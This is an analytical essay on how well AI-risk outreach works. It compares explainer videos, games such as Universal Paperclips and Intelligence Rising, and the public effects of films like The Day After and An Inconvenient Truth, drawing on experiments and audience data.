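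People may also need to come across an idea several times before they act on it. Miotti and colleagues use a rule of thumb from marketing that people have to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. They calculate that the $16 million a year they would like to spend on advertising would let ControlAI show its advertisements about three times to every American adult, or about 30 times to a tenth of them. By that rule, most people would not remember the message if ControlAI spread the money evenly, even though it would reach ten times as many.

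The rule comes from selling products. Miotti and colleagues also hope that returns continue after dozens of viewings, but they admit that no academic research supports this. Someone who found the argument unconvincing the first three times may just be annoyed by seeing it 27 more times. A course or a series of videos can add something new each time.

If repetition matters, it is also harder to tell how much each video contributed. Suppose someone watches the Rational Animations video in March and does nothing, sees two more videos over the spring, and sends an email after watching Siliconversations in June. Counting clicks would attribute the email entirely to the Siliconversations video, although the earlier videos may have done most of the persuading. This could explain part of the difference between the two ControlAI videos. If so, dropping every video that gets few clicks might also reduce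 the response to the ones that get many.

### Why careers take years to show

Even people who take a course usually need much more preparation before they can work on AI risk. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes answers from 61 people about their plans after AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Most intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many others planned to read more, apply for a PhD or another degree, or finish one.

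Someone who watched the first AI in Context video in July 2025, took a course that winter and started a two-year master's degree in September 2026 would be looking for a job in 2028. Until then, a survey of people working in the field would miss them. A donor who judged the channel after one year by how many viewers had taken jobs in the field would mainly count people who were ready to do so before they saw it, and who are the most likely to have done so anyway.

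Waiting a few years makes it easier to count how many viewers took up careers in the field, but harder to tell why they did. By 2028 this viewer will have seen many other videos and several years of news about AI, and made friends in the field, and may not remember what came first. Courses could avoid relying on memory by asking people at sign-up what led them to the course, then contacting them all three years later, including those who dropped out.

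## What have games about AI risk achieved?

A video can explain why a company in a race might skip a safety test. In a game, the player can run the company, skip the test because a rival is catching up, and lose as a result. They can then play again more cautiously and see whether that works. Designers hope that people will understand a mistake better after making it themselves.

For a game's choices to teach players about AI risk, the wrong choice has to look reasonable at the time. If one option is obviously safe and the other obviously reckless, players only learn which one to pick.

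Players also learn whatever rules the designer wrote, which may not match the real world. A designer who is optimistic about safety research can let it prevent every disaster, and a pessimist can make disaster unavoidable. A video maker can be just as wrong, but usually has to give reasons, which viewers can reject, whereas a game's rules come without reasons.

### Universal Paperclips

Frank Lantz, a professor of game studies, released Universal Paperclips, the best-known game about AI risk, as a free browser game in October 2017. He started the project to learn JavaScript and expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months.

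Lantz borrowed the theme from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. In the game, the player is that AI. *2017: Universal Paperclips*, an essay in the series *50 Years of Text Games*, describes how the game develops. At first, each click makes one paperclip. Sales pay for wire, marketing and machines that make paperclips automatically. The player then needs more computing power, which people only provide if they trust the AI, so the player earns their trust by curing baldness and bringing about world peace.

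Later the player turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips and sends self-replicating probes into space. The probes work better with more independence, but some drift from the original goal and start a war. The game ends when the universe runs out of matter.

Most of these steps are just the next way to make a number go up. This illustrates well Bostrom's argument that an AI could destroy people without hating them if its goal left them out.

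Wired reported that 450,000 people played Universal Paperclips in its first 11 days, most of them to the end. The total later reached two million. Not all players thought it was about AI. One critic read it as a picture of capitalism, and others wrote about how addictive it was. Its designer, Frank Lantz, wanted players to think both about why they couldn't stop clicking and about what it might be like to be an all-powerful AI.

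Nobody has surveyed players about what they learned. In a 2024 online discussion about grants, one sceptic couldn't name anyone who had gone into technical safety work because of the game, or any policy it had helped to change. Someone else knew several people who had come across ideas about AI safety through it, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. A third person had played it six to twelve months before reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book convinced this person to make AI risk a priority, but the game had made the book's ideas easier to take in.

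### Games made as warnings

In January 2018, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge, released a mod (an add-on that changes an existing game) for the strategy game Civilization V, with outreach in mind from the start. Players of Civilization lead a society from ancient times into the space age, and one way to win is to launch a spaceship. The Verge's *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod* explains that the mod replaced the spaceship with a superintelligent AI.

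In one game, AI research brings players closer to winning but also raises a worldwide counter called "AI risk". If the counter fills up, a rogue AI appears and everyone loses immediately. Players can keep the counter down by building safety labs in their own cities and paying smaller states to build them too. Since the labs protect everyone but only their builder pays for them, each player has a reason to leave building them to others. Players who have just lost because nobody paid for the labs may remember this problem better than people who watched a short video about it.

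In CSER's announcement, Shahar Avin, who managed the project, called games an excellent way to bring a complex message to a wide audience. He told The Verge that the centre also wanted to interest people with the right skills and test its own ideas. He was surprised by how hard it became to manage AI risk with an aggressive neighbour on either side, because the wars used up all the resources. This was useful to the centre, but it isn't evidence of what the public learned from the mod.

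MIT Technology Review reported that Avin knew the mod might feed people's fears. He argued that players see both the risk and the tools for reducing it. The mod could also reassure players too much. Enough safety labs reliably keep the counter low, so players might conclude that AI safety is only a matter of spending more money.

The Choice Before Us is a more recent browser game. Its developer, who goes by Nick, made it for the Future of Life Institute's 2025 contest for creative work based on the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Nick wanted a game that people could share with friends and relatives who had heard of AI alignment but didn't see why it mattered.

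The player runs a small AI lab and soon faces a rival. The lab loses resources to the rival if it grows too slowly, but causes a disaster for everyone if it grows too fast without working on alignment. Later, the player can support or oppose a set of safety rules. If the rules pass, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. The pressure continues, because by then the world depends on the player's AI for medicine and new materials. As the AI becomes more powerful, the game's buttons and menus stop working normally, which Nick intended to be unsettling.

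Players win by building the AI tools that the essay recommends, which are limited in scope and help people instead of replacing them. Players therefore learn one side's answer along with the problem. Nick says that the game isn't a simulation and that some of its rules are there for fun.

The first published reactions came from readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed AI risk for years, rather than from the kind of newcomer Nick had in mind. One reader enjoyed gradually realising that the three things they had been upgrading were A, G and I, for artificial general intelligence. Another tried the game for about a minute and expected to be confused about what was going on.

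### A year's work on Mineralis

The most informative public account of a game's results concerns Mineralis, which isn't about AI. Its developer spent a year on it, hoping players would arrive at ideas from effective altruism as they played, without being lectured. The developer had reason to think this could work, because games such as Final Fantasy VII had made them care more about global welfare years before they heard of effective altruism.

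Mineralis came out on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Reviewers praised its depth, but only about a thousand people played the main part. The developer then interviewed ten of the reviewers, and none said the game had changed their thinking or behaviour.

The developer had estimated the game's value beforehand and was optimistic, but later found that the estimates combined too many uncertain numbers to support any conclusion. They had also expected too many players and underestimated how much marketing, or luck, it takes to find them. Much of the work on a game has nothing to do with its message, and it is hard to tell during development which parts players will find meaningful. The developer concluded that writing text would be a much leaner way to deliver a message, and decided to focus more on AI alignment.

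Ten interviews can rule out a large effect but not a small one. If 26% of players had changed their minds, there would be about a 5% chance that ten randomly chosen players would all say they hadn't. If only 1% had, that chance would be about 90%. Reviewers also aren't typical players, and people don't always notice what has influenced them. But 1% of a thousand players is only ten people, so the small audience would make Mineralis a poor use of a year even if the interviews missed a small effect.

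Mineralis was released, but there was no public sign of another game about AI risk almost two years after it was funded. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports speculative longtermist projects, gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to make a game about the stop button problem, which is how to build an AI that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get itself switched off. The fund believed that the company had put in the promised hours. The grant's evaluator still thought games were a promising way to explain ideas about safety, but probably wouldn't have made the same grant again. They pointed out that most early-stage projects of this kind fail, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a good engineer's time at market rates.

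### Games and videos per year of work

Comparing Mineralis with a successful video requires some assumptions. The first AI in Context video cost about $160,000, or about 1.45 years of labour if a year of skilled work costs $110,000. Suppose also that each Mineralis player spent ten hours on the game and that the average Universal Paperclips player spent one hour, which is probably too low. Lantz's nine months count here as full-time work, although he was also teaching.

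| | Years of labour | Players or views per year of labour | Hours of attention per year of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineralis | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI in Context video, with the audience its makers expected | 1.45 | 10,000–34,000 | 1,600–5,400 |
| AI in Context video, by December 2025 | 1.45 | 6.1 million | 960,000 |
| Universal Paperclips | 0.75 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |

Per year of work, the successful video got about 6,000 times as many views as Mineralis got players, and people spent almost 100 times as many hours watching it as playing Mineralis. But if the video had drawn only the 15,000 to 50,000 views its makers expected, Mineralis would have received more hours of attention per year of work. A hit game can also do at least as well as a hit video. Results vary much more between hits and ordinary releases than between games and videos.

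The chance of a hit is therefore what matters to a donor. The Mineralis developer guesses that only about one small game in a thousand stands out, because people upload hundreds of them every day to sites like itch.io. Videos also face enormous competition, but each of AI in Context's first two videos drew millions of views.

An hour of play may also contain less about AI risk than an hour of video. Someone playing Universal Paperclips spends a lot of time adjusting prices and buying wire, while a good explainer video stays on its subject nearly throughout. Games would make up for this if people took in much more by doing something than by listening.

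### Does taking part persuade people more than reading?

Three experiments published in 2026 give some idea, though none of them used a game. In two of them, described in *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. The system asked each person about their circumstances, made up the beginning of an event that might affect them, and suggested the next few words whenever they stopped typing. They could accept the suggestion or write something else.

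In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, participants spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert's story about the same general issue, and a second used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

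The researchers measured how close the problem felt to people's own lives and whether they supported policies to deal with it. The table gives the advantage of co-writing in standard deviations:

| | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, compared with reading | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellites, compared with reading | 0.38 | 0.54 |
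| Satellites, compared with unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy opinions much more for satellites. This may be because fewer people had fixed views on satellite security. In the first experiment, the effect on policy attitudes was close to zero among people who already knew something about science funding. However, the first experiment used two questions to measure attitudes and the second used seven, so the subject may not explain the whole difference.

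The comparison with reading doesn't isolate the effect of taking part. In the science funding experiment, one group wrote about their own delayed appointment while the other read about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The stories differed in who wrote them, who they were about and whether they ended well. To separate these effects, researchers could ask a third group to read a story about their own lives written entirely by the system.

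*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this for climate change. American parents read about two possible versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some read a factual report, some read an AI-written letter from a stranger living in 2050, and others read a letter that appeared to come from their own child, using the name, age and location the parents had given.

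Both letters made parents feel more concern for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on parents' support for a package of climate policies, or on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letter from their own child was no more effective than the stranger's. The letters also seemed to make the good future feel less likely, which could put people off working for it.

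The trial can't rule out a modest effect on giving. The share of parents who donated was 3 to 4 percentage points higher after the letters than after the report, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 points lower to 10 points higher. The analysis included only people who had read both versions of the future, which left 659 in the report group but only 480 in the group with letters from their own child. If parents who disliked the letters were more likely to stop reading, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

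The different results could mean that personal stories work only when people help to write them, but familiarity with the topic could explain the results just as well. Most Americans have heard about climate change for decades, while few have thought about satellite security. AI risk is becoming more familiar, so interactive stories may have less effect on people's opinions now than they would have had in 2023.

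None of the three experiments tested the special advantage of games, because participants had no goal to pursue and couldn't lose. A direct test would randomly assign some people to play The Choice Before Us for half an hour and others to watch a recording of someone playing it. Both groups would see the same events and message, so any difference would come from making the choices.

### Playing the race to advanced AI

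Intelligence Rising gets closer to the real situation by having groups of people play against each other. A facilitator leads the role-play, and teams act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. A full game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that they put a lot of effort into a shorter version, but it didn't work. He also finds that people who play online tend to lose interest or start answering emails.

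Usually there are two government teams and two company teams. On each turn, a team can take two policy actions it invents, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a rival, and divides its research effort between different technologies. It can keep some of this secret. The teams decide without knowing what the others are doing, and the facilitator then works out what happens. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe, and earlier safety work improves the odds.

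*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, companies often talked to governments about safety but neglected it themselves as the race got closer. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop AI together, at least one team usually broke the agreement. The facilitator gave the deploying team an explicit chance to wait in almost every game, but no team delayed because of an immediate safety concern.

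This last result is striking because many players already knew about concerns over AI safety. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the group worked in AI development or AI governance, or were training to. Players gave in to the temptation to cut corners even when they knew the argument against it, and a game can let people feel that temptation.

The game is weaker evidence about what real leaders would do. Players face no real consequences, and after four hours most probably want to see how the story ends. The rules also reward teams for getting ahead. The facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper, which acknowledges that their views may have steered events. They also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would take rapid progress more seriously. Real progress turned out to be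 closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts, but players could not have known this at the time.

CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes surveys of participants before and after the game, which could show what people learn from it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those results for a later paper and reported only the facilitators' impressions. The facilitators thought players arrived fairly sure how AI would develop and became less sure as they played. That may be a valuable lesson for a policymaker, but it is different from becoming more worried.

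Other exercises have had officials as players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. They played cabinet ministers whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and harming a national champion. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring the first developer no longer solved the problem.

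The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about whether they were in one. They concluded that governments should agree on a definition in advance and develop their own ability to test AI models, so they don't have to depend on what a developer tells them. The best sign that the exercise had worked would be a ministry doing these things afterwards.

### Which games are worth paying for?

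The Mineralis developer's pessimism is mostly about small studios that spend a long time on one game. A browser game can be much cheaper to make. One enthusiast used Claude to make AI Dev Tycoon, a simple game about running an AI company under political pressure. If AI tools cut the work on a small game from a year to a week, a developer could release 50 games a year. If each game had a one-in-a-thousand chance of standing out, the chance that at least one would do so is only about 5%. Other developers have the same tools, so competition will probably increase.

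A talented designer should have better odds than that, but may struggle to make AI risk fun. Designers of games that teach well usually discard dozens of ideas before they find one that people enjoy. Railroad Tycoon 2 teaches players about debt, dividends and bankruptcy because running a railway happens to be fun and involves all three. Someone who starts with a message can't count on finding a game to fit it. After Mineralis, its developer built four prototypes of a strategy game about AI, none of them enjoyable, and then tried an incremental game, the genre of Universal Paperclips and The Choice Before Us. Incremental games are about uncontrolled growth, which suits AI risk unusually well.

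The developer thinks senior designers at large studios have a much better chance of influencing players. These studios already have an audience and a marketing budget, but a big game takes years to make, so its picture of AI could be out of date by release. Donors also can't afford to commission one, but they could offer designers free advice from AI researchers or, as CSER did, pay for mods of popular games. Either option would cost far less than a new game and wouldn't require the donor to make something fun from scratch.

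Workshops avoid the problem of finding an audience, because the organisers invite the players. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising reached an estimated 400 to 750 people in almost 200 hours of play, based on the usual group sizes. With one facilitator per game, that is 16 to 30 minutes of the facilitator's time per participant, not counting preparation or the years spent developing the game. Clients paid for about half of the sessions. Local groups can also run exercises that others have designed. A Montreal group, for example, advertised an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, in which players take roles such as the US government or an AI company's safety team and act out the months after January 2028.

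Reaching 750 people would be a terrible result for a public video, but it could be an excellent one for a workshop if a few dozen of them were officials who would have to handle a real crisis. A donor who wants to reach officials therefore has good reason to prefer a workshop to a game on Steam. For reaching the general public, a cheap browser game is a more sensible gamble than a year-long project, particularly if the developer tests an early version on strangers and drops the game if they don't want to keep playing.

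Browser games can collect better evidence than most videos. With permission, a developer could record whether players invested in safety on their first attempt and after losing, and whether they followed a link at the end. But players who invested more the second time might only have worked out the rules. A short survey sent a month later to players and to people who had signed up but were still waiting for access would show whether players had learned anything about AI.

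## Do games reach different people from explainer videos?

Even a game with few players could be worth making if videos would never have reached them. Nick, the developer of The Choice Before Us, thinks a game sometimes gets a message across when an essay wouldn't. Whether games reach different people from videos depends on who uses each medium, who comes across a particular game or video, and who stays long enough to take in the message. Surveys provide good figures on who plays games and who uses YouTube, but far less is known about who finds or finishes games and videos about AI risk.

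### Who plays games and who uses YouTube?

Most Americans do at least one of these, and a large share do both. The Entertainment Software Association's *Essential Facts About the U.S. Video Game Industry* (2026) puts the average player's age at 37 and the share of adults who play for at least an hour a week at 63%. More than half of players are 35 or older, according to AFP's *US gamers getting older as industry reports growth*. Men and boys make up 53% of players. The gap between the sexes is widest among the young and reverses in old age:

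| Age | Males who play weekly | Females who play weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 14–29 | 91% | 73% |
| 30–45 | 78% | 63% |
| 46–61 | 58% | 54% |
| 62–80 | 47% | 52% |

These figures may be too high. Kotaku (2026) notes that the association exists to promote the games industry, and that its count of players fell from 214.4 million in 2020 to 190.6 million in 2024. The count has since risen to 212.3 million. Gallup found far fewer players in 2025. *Video Games and Wellbeing* (James and Jones) reports that only 48% of adults said they played even once a year. Anyone who plays weekly also plays yearly, so the two surveys can't both be right if they measured the same activity. The association counts phone games, and some people who do puzzles on their phones may not think of them as video games.

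In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 84% of US adults used YouTube and 48% used it daily, according to MarketingProfs' *Social media platform trends in the US*. NDTV's *YouTube Leads UK Online Viewing With 51 Minutes Daily* reports that 94% of adult internet users in the UK used YouTube in May 2025.

Because 84% of American adults use YouTube, no large group can be missing from it. Even if every man used it, at least 68% of women would have to as well. The same minimum applies to people over 35 and to people without a university degree, since each group also makes up at least half of adults.

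Only 16% of adults don't use YouTube, so games can't reach many people who are never on it. Even if all of those adults played games, they would be only a quarter of adult players by the association's count, or a third by Gallup's. Players also spend 8.5 hours a week on video platforms such as YouTube and Twitch, over an hour more than they spend playing, according to *Gamers spend more time on social video than games* (Elliott, 2024).

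GamesIndustry.biz's *New report claims gamers spend more time watching videos about gaming* describes all 8.5 hours as videos about games. That is hard to believe, because the same article says only 24% of console and PC players watch such videos at least monthly. If that 24% did nearly all the watching, they would average about 35 hours a week. The 8.5 hours probably covers videos of every kind, which means players are already on the platforms where explainers appear.

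Education makes little difference to the share of leisure time people spend on games and computers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) combines video games with board games, social media and other leisure computing. In 2025, people aged 25 and over whose education ended with high school spent 33 minutes a day on these activities, and those with a degree spent 26. But people with degrees also had over an hour less leisure a day, and both groups spent just under 10% of it this way. Among full-time workers, the lowest-paid quarter spent 39 minutes a day and the best-paid quarter spent 22, though their total leisure differed by only half an hour. Lower-paid workers tend to be younger, which may explain some of this gap.

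The kind of game matters more to a campaign than whether it makes a game. Among female players, 71% regularly play puzzle games and 22% play strategy games, compared with 49% and 39% of male players. About two-thirds of strategy players are therefore male, and very few are over 62, so CSER's Civilization mod probably reached mostly men and boys. A puzzle game with the same message could have reached an older audience with more women.

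Playing time is also very uneven. In a June 2026 survey for Bain's *Gaming Report*, the most active fifth of players accounted for almost 60% of all hours played, about six times as much per person as the rest. A designer who puts the main point at the end of a ten-hour game will reach mainly these enthusiasts.

### Who watches videos about AI risk?

Messinger acknowledged that 80,000 Hours lacked good data on who was watching its two hit videos. When the second video came out, the team still listed two tasks as future work in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*: working out the value of each view and reaching the team's preferred audience.

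The evidence on who watched the charity's first video is indirect. The charity announced the video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. If all of them had watched it once, they would have accounted for less than 6% of its views by December 2025, so most of the audience must have come from elsewhere. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube offered it to them also rose over time. Messinger takes this as a sign that later viewers liked it even more than the first ones, many of whom came from the newsletter. The video clearly reached beyond the charity's existing readers, but its audience may still have been mostly people interested in AI.

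Individual creators have shared a little more, mainly in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, where Abramovitch ranked the channels. Miles estimates that people have spent about 97 million minutes watching his videos on Computerphile and 46 million watching his own channel. About two-thirds of his viewing time has therefore come from people who already watched a computer science channel and came across AI risk there.

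Trazzi's TikTok clips reached an older audience than he had planned. In his Manifund grant application, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, he argued that most outreach misses younger people, who get their information from TikTok. He cited a student who left MIT for an AI safety job as an example of the talent he wanted to reach. But 88% of his viewers were over 25, 61% were over 35, and a third were in the United States.

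TikTok's users are older than many people assume, which partly explains why Trazzi reached more viewers aged 25 to 34 than aged 18 to 24. According to EMARKETER's *Millennials, not teens, make up TikTok's largest audience*, the app had 36.5 million American visitors in the older group and 24.5 million in the younger in May 2026, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Trazzi's ratio was at least 2.25 to 1. The comparison is rough because most of his viewers lived outside the United States and he collected his figures in 2025. Still, anyone who picks a platform for its young users should check the ages of the people they reach.

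Advertising rates are another clue about who watches. Advertisers paid $14.80 per thousand playbacks with advertisements on Trazzi's YouTube channel. He estimated that this was near the top 2.5% of American rates, based on the first website he found. High rates suggest that viewers have money to spend, but rates also depend on where viewers live and what a video is about, and a software company may pay well to reach students with little money.

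A channel can also get many views from the same few people. Dickens suggested giving a video less credit for views from existing subscribers, which he believes YouTubers can see. Without that data, if a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, an evaluator could treat the extra 90,000 as new people. This rule is crude, but creators already have the data to apply it.

### What did people think they were choosing?

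Someone who clicks on a video called "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" has usually chosen it for its subject. Players mostly want entertainment, and their two main reasons for playing are to relax and to have fun, according to the Entertainment Software Association. When they consider a new game, 52% care about the price, 47% about how well it plays and 41% about the story. A game could therefore reach someone who enjoys factory-management games but would never click on a lecture about AI.

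A game can reach people who wouldn't watch an explainer video only if it doesn't look like a lecture. Nothing in the name Universal Paperclips suggests a warning about AI, which probably brought in many players with no interest in the subject. It also meant that some of them never noticed the warning. A title such as "Stop the Rogue AI" would make the message harder to miss but would put off many of the people the designer most wanted to reach. A designer can compromise by revealing the subject during play, before most people quit.

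Video makers can use the same approach. 80,000 Hours avoids pure explainers and looks for stories it can attach technical points to. On TikTok, people often don't choose a subject, because the app plays one clip after another. Trazzi mixed clips about AI safety with clips on other AI news, hoping that viewers would gradually move from the news to the safety clips. A clip of Sam Altman explaining that ChatGPT conversations might not stay private in a lawsuit got about 600,000 views. A clip of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on how quickly AI might improve got 55,000. One commenter complained that some of the most popular clips barely touched on safety.

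Paid promotion also reaches people who didn't go looking for the subject. They may be less interested, as Nanda objected, but someone replied that reaching them might be more useful if the aim is for more people to hear of AI risk at all.

People who finish a game are also likely to differ from people who finish a video. Someone who watches a 40-minute explainer to the end is probably interested in the argument, while someone who finishes Universal Paperclips may just enjoy making numbers go up. The player is more likely to be new to AI risk, but also more likely to remember the game without its point about AI. Most people quit both games and videos before the end. On Trazzi's most popular clip, which had 1.4 million views, only 18% of viewers were still watching halfway through.

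### Where do players find the game?

A game can miss new audiences because of where it is first shared. Nick wanted The Choice Before Us to reach newcomers, but it first went to LessWrong readers. He hoped they would pass it on to friends, but nobody has published figures on whether they did.

The developer of Survive99, in which players face scenarios such as losing their job to AI, also asked LessWrong readers, in *I built a survival sim for AGI collapse*, whether the game's message was too gloomy or not gloomy enough. LessWrong readers were the wrong people to ask, since many of them have read about extinction for years. The developer reported that 80% of players failed the section on jobs, but this is hard to interpret without knowing who those players were.

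Intelligence Rising reaches yet another audience, because its organisers invite the players or run the game for clients. Many players already work in AI or AI governance. That suits a workshop for decision-makers, but a donor can't judge from this audience whether a game on a public website would attract newcomers.

Many people also watch games without playing them. The total in Tubefilter's *YouTube Gaming hit 8.8 billion hours of watchtime in 2025* (2026) is more than 6,000 times the hours people had spent watching AI in Context's first video by that December. Some of this viewing is of "Let's Play" videos, in which someone plays a game and talks over it. Players aged 18 to 24 watch the most gaming content on YouTube, and more than half of them watch at least two hours a week, according to Creator Handbook's *Study analyzes VTuber gaming trends on YouTube*.

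If a popular streamer plays a game about AI risk, most of the audience will be the streamer's regular viewers. They may never have heard of AI risk, which is good for the campaign, but they won't make the choices that are supposed to distinguish games from videos. The streamer will also talk over the game's message and may make fun of it.

### How could researchers compare the two audiences?

No published study appears to have compared people who play games about AI risk with people who watch explainers about it. The experiments on interactive stories don't show who would choose to take part, because the researchers recruited the participants and gave them something to read or write.

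To compare games and videos well, a team could make a half-hour browser game and a half-hour video that tell the same story, about a lab that skips a safety test to beat a rival. It would then advertise both in several places, such as a strategy-game forum, a puzzle site, TikTok and LessWrong. In each place, the team would randomly assign which of the two advertisements each person saw. It would give each advertisement a separate link to track where people came from and what it cost to attract them.

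Before starting, people would answer a few questions about their age, education and familiarity with the idea that AI could escape human control. The questions have to come first, because afterwards everyone will have heard of the idea. They also have to be short, or the people who came for fun will leave. The team would record how far each person got and whether they reached the main argument. A month later, it would contact everyone who had agreed to a follow-up, including people who quit after a minute, and ask what they remembered and whether they had acted on it. A small payment would help, since otherwise mostly fans would reply.

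Suppose, for illustration, that $1,000 of advertising brings either 1,000 people to the video or 500 to the game. If 40% of the viewers and 80% of the players have never heard the argument, each reaches 400 newcomers. The game's percentage is twice as high, but the game gains the campaign nothing over the video unless more of its 400 newcomers stay, remember the message or act on it.

Even then, players might remember more because they differed from video viewers to begin with. Researchers could separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the audience by recruiting a second group through a general survey and asking everyone whether they would rather play a game or watch a video. Half would get their choice, and the other half would be randomly assigned to one or the other. If people who wanted the game learned just as much from the video, the game's only advantage would be that it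 attracts them. If they learned much less from the video, or switched it off, there would be a good case for making games for that audience.

### When is a different audience worth more?

If the aim is to spread the argument, reaching someone new is worth more than reaching someone who already knows it. At the Harvard talk, newcomers changed their estimates most. But the size of the new audience matters too. Suppose a campaign has made one successful video and can afford either another video or a game. The second video would reach a million people, 700,000 of whom saw the first. The game would reach 200,000 people, only 20,000 of whom saw the first video. The second video would still reach more new people, 300,000 compared with 180,000. Reaching the other 700,000 again is also useful if people need to hear a message several times before they act.

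For other aims, the value of reaching new people depends on what they can do. A campaign to influence Congress gains little from players in Brazil, and two-thirds of Trazzi's TikTok viewers had no representative in Congress to write to. A recruiter might be glad to reach 15-year-olds who like strategy games, since some people, like Nanda, first come across these ideas as teenagers. A donor who expects advanced AI within three years would value reaching them much less.

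Reaching a new audience also won't help if people everywhere find the message weak. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about existential risk did badly in most of the groups they tested, but less badly among people aged 18 to 24. People that age are also likely to play games and watch others play them, so they are the most promising audience for a game about extinction.

A campaign could also reach gamers by paying a gaming YouTuber they already watch to talk about AI risk for five minutes. This would be quicker than making a game, and the campaign would know roughly how many people to expect. To be the better choice, a new game would have to cost less or teach players something they wouldn't learn by listening.

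## Have films, campaigns or events moved public concern and lawmakers?

A video or game can succeed with its own audience without changing national opinion. Even if each of the 8.9 million views of AI in Context's first video had come from a different American adult, the video would have reached only about one adult in thirty. To change national opinion, a message usually has to become news, so that people hear about it without watching the video. Two films about other dangers became news, and researchers measured what happened next.

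### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film that follows families in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear war. More than 80 million Americans watched it. Groups campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons held viewing parties and hoped to gain recruits, while conservatives feared the film would cause panic.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening the film aired, some before it and some after. They found no great change in views on nuclear war or arms. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and saw no sign of a new movement. Unexpectedly, the film helped President Reagan, even though it seemed to criticise his arms build-up. People may have rallied round him because they felt threatened.

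Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on people's minds after the broadcast, and they were more likely to say they would act to prevent it, especially if they had watched the film. But they also felt less able to make a difference.

Both results can be right, since someone can think about nuclear war more often without changing their mind about how many missiles the country needs. The telephone survey also began on the evening of the broadcast, when people had already been reading about the film for weeks, so it would have missed any effect of the publicity. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared among people who never watched the film, but the publicity may not have caused all of them, because new American missiles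 began arriving in Europe that month.

Any longer-term effect is hard to see. Powell notes in a master's thesis that Americans' sense that nuclear war was close had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared.

The best case for the film's influence is its effect on Reagan, who saw it at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) credits the film with helping to change American strategy, a shift that historians call "Reagan's Reversal". But Mental Floss quotes more of the diary entry, in which Reagan concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent. That was already his policy, and his government went on sending missiles to Europe. If the film did change his mind, a private screening was enough, though he might never have asked to see it if ABC hadn't been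 about to show it to the whole country.

### An Inconvenient Truth

The evidence on *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, is better because some people lived much nearer than others to a cinema that showed it. In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) compared areas within ten miles of such a cinema with areas further away. He measured behaviour using 12,902 purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions, from the seller Carbonfund.

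In June and July 2006, when the film earned most of its money, offset purchases in the nearby areas rose by about 50% relative to the others. Outside those months the two groups followed similar trends, so the film is a much more likely cause than a general change of mood. The effect was weaker in the third and fourth months and close to zero by the fifth. Carbonfund's offsets usually covered a year, so people who had formed a habit should have bought again in the summer of 2007. Jacobsen found no sign that they did, though Carbonfund hadn't sent them a reminder.

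The 50% rise also came from a very low base, amounting to 182 extra purchases at Carbonfund, worth about $16,000. Jacobsen's rough estimate for all sellers is 7,280 extra purchases, enough to offset a year's emissions from 5,500 American households. The film took about $20 million at the box office in those two months, or about 3 million viewers at $6.50 a ticket. Roughly one in 420 of them bought an offset because of the film. That share is about half the lowest estimate for Siliconversations viewers who emailed a politician, but the average offset cost about $100 and an email is free.

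Viewers may have acted in other ways that Jacobsen couldn't measure. The film's specific suggestions, such as driving less and changing a light bulb, appeared only during the closing credits and didn't include buying offsets. The share of Americans who told Pew that human activity was warming the planet rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006. The film may have contributed, but that comparison lacks a control group of people who lived too far away to see it.

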